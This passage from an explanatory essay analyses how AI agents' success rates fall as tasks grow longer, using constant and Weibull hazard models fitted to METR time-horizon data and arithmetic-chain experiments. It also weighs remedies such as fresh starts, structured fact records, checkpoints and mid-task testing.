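- 80% success: 27 × 0.322 = 8.7 hours
- 99% success: 27 × 0.0145 = 0.39 hours, or about 23 minutes

If the hazard is constant, a manager who needs 99% reliability should give the agent tasks that would take a skilled person up to about 23 minutes. The agent may finish such a task in one minute or in forty, so the figure isn't a limit on the agent's running time.

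The model also explains why an agent that can do one day's work may not be able to do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and the same chance of completing Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of completing both. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many smaller ones, all of which must succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

### Testing the model against METR's data

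*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, found that the tasks agents completed half the time were four to six times as long as those they completed 80% of the time. With a constant hazard, the ratio would be about 3.1. If the original ratio still held, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of 4.5 to 6.8 hours, rather than 8.7. METR considered its data too limited to measure horizons at very high success rates such as 95%.

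Later analyses fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a number k to the half-life formula:

0.5^((t/H)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Hamilton found values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. Applied to a 27-hour horizon, these give:

| k | Length for 80% success | Length for 99% success | Success on 54-hour tasks |
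|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 25% |
| 0.9 | 7.7 hours | 15 minutes | 27% |
| 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 35% |

With a lower k, the agent does better on very long tasks but worse on short ones. The estimate for 99% success varies more than sixteenfold, so the 23-minute figure is too uncertain to plan around without testing the agent on tasks of about that length.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that the hazard probably isn't constant and that it falls during a task. But as Ord noted in his first paper, a falling hazard can also come from mixing easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a 20% chance of failure in each hour, and half are easy, with a 2% chance. The average hazard in the first hour is 11%. After ten hours, most runs on hard tasks have failed, so the average hazard among the remaining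 runs is about 4%, even though no task has become safer. Similarly, older surgeons can look better as a group because weaker surgeons retired early.

Zhao shows that METR's success curves can't distinguish these explanations. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If the hazard within each task is constant, completing a task four times in a row is as hard as completing one task four times as long, so the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time should be a quarter of the ordinary time horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of two versions of METR's data in which that length was shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4. In Zhao's model, this corresponds to a k of about 1.6, so the hazard would rise within a task even though the overall curve makes it appear to fall.

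This conclusion also depends on the first hour of a long task being as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested the equivalent assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step used the previous result. The first 24 steps of each 48-step chain also served as a separate task. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, tried 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed.

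So the same steps became harder when they were part of a longer task. The drop was larger for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, at 31.5 percentage points over the first 48 steps of a 96-step chain. In a follow-up experiment, most of Qwen3-8B's drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens.

This weakens the case for a rising hazard in METR's data, because if long tasks are harder from the start, repeated runs can make the hazard seem to rise when it doesn't. Zhao checked the arithmetic chains more directly by looking at the halfway point of each run. The share of 48-step runs with no errors was about 50 percentage points lower than a constant hazard would have produced, so the hazard did rise on these chains. It may not rise in METR's software tasks, where an agent can run its program, find a mistake and fix it.

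### What helps, and what it costs

The cheapest remedy is a fresh start. Laban and Hayashi compared several ways of giving GPT-4o the same information, with these average scores on four kinds of task:

| How GPT-4o got the instruction | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message, in a new conversation | 90.9 |
| In pieces, then all repeated at the end | 76.6 |
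| In pieces, with earlier ones repeated at every turn | 65.3 |
| In pieces | 59.1 |

Repeating everything at the end of the old conversation recovered about half of the loss, while giving the pieces in a new conversation recovered 94%. The earlier exchange still hurt the model's performance after it had all the facts. But for a fresh start, someone has to collect those facts, and useful work may get lost. Claude Code became forgetful when a fault kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and in the study by Li and colleagues, blanking earlier answers turned about one success in seven into a failure. A fresh start is therefore best when a short message can contain everything the agent needs.

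For longer projects, the agent can keep an explicit record of current facts. Fan and colleagues instructed models to list how each relevant fact had changed, with turn numbers, before answering. On 60 of their conversations, this raised accuracy by 32 to 67 percentage points, depending on the model and the memory system. Judging by a comparison with equally long unstructured notes, 15 to 32 of those points came from the structure. The method added only 155 tokens of instruction and up to 250 words of notes per answer.

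A more elaborate version updated its record after every turn, using an extra call to the model each time. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it was right only 36% of the time, but that was more than double the accuracy with the full conversation alone. Keeping a record also introduced new errors, because when one fact changed, this version sometimes treated other facts as outdated when they were still correct.

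Checkpoints divide a long task into parts and test each part before the agent continues. If an agent has a constant hazard and a half-life of 27 hours, it completes each third of a 27-hour task with probability 0.5^(1/3), or 79%. Suppose a perfect check follows each part and the agent gets one more try if it fails. The chance of completing the whole task rises from 50% to

(1 − 0.206²)³ = 0.88

The agent does at most about 21% more work on average, not counting the checks. If the checks catch only half of the failures, this limit rises to 67%.

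Real gains will probably be smaller, because an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. Zhao cites a finding that in 83% of cases in METR's data, an agent's repeated runs of a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. The check should also come from outside the agent where possible, because in Sinha's experiments, telling models to verify their own answers didn't fully stop errors from leading to more errors. Testing a program automatically takes little effort, but checking a legal argument may take a lawyer several hours.

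None of these remedies shows how reliable an agent is halfway through its work. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over two years of releases. Their consistency measures compare complete runs with each other, so they don't show whether an agent gets worse during a run.

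To test an agent under realistic mid-task conditions, a tester could copy the context it has built up after, say, 200 steps of real work and add a task with a known answer. The tester would then compare the result with the same task in an empty context. The original agent can keep working while its copy takes the test, whereas an air traffic controller can't stop work to take a reaction test. Sinha's false histories and Zhao's matched chains are simple versions of this method, and both revealed problems that a short test from a clean start would have missed.

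Simulated conversations can be cheap. Laban and Hayashi estimated that theirs cost roughly 2.5 cents each, or about $5,000 in total. Contexts from real work are longer and may contain private information, and one saved context covers only one of the many conditions an agent can get into. Replaying a conversation also keeps the user's messages fixed, although a real user might have replied differently to a different answer.

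Agents that remember earlier sessions need such tests repeatedly. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 testing practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They point out that an agent with a growing memory becomes a different system from one week to the next, even if nobody updates it. They recommend measuring its normal behavior again during use and deciding in advance when old test results expire. If the results expire during a military operation, that could mean withdrawing the agent until someone retests it.
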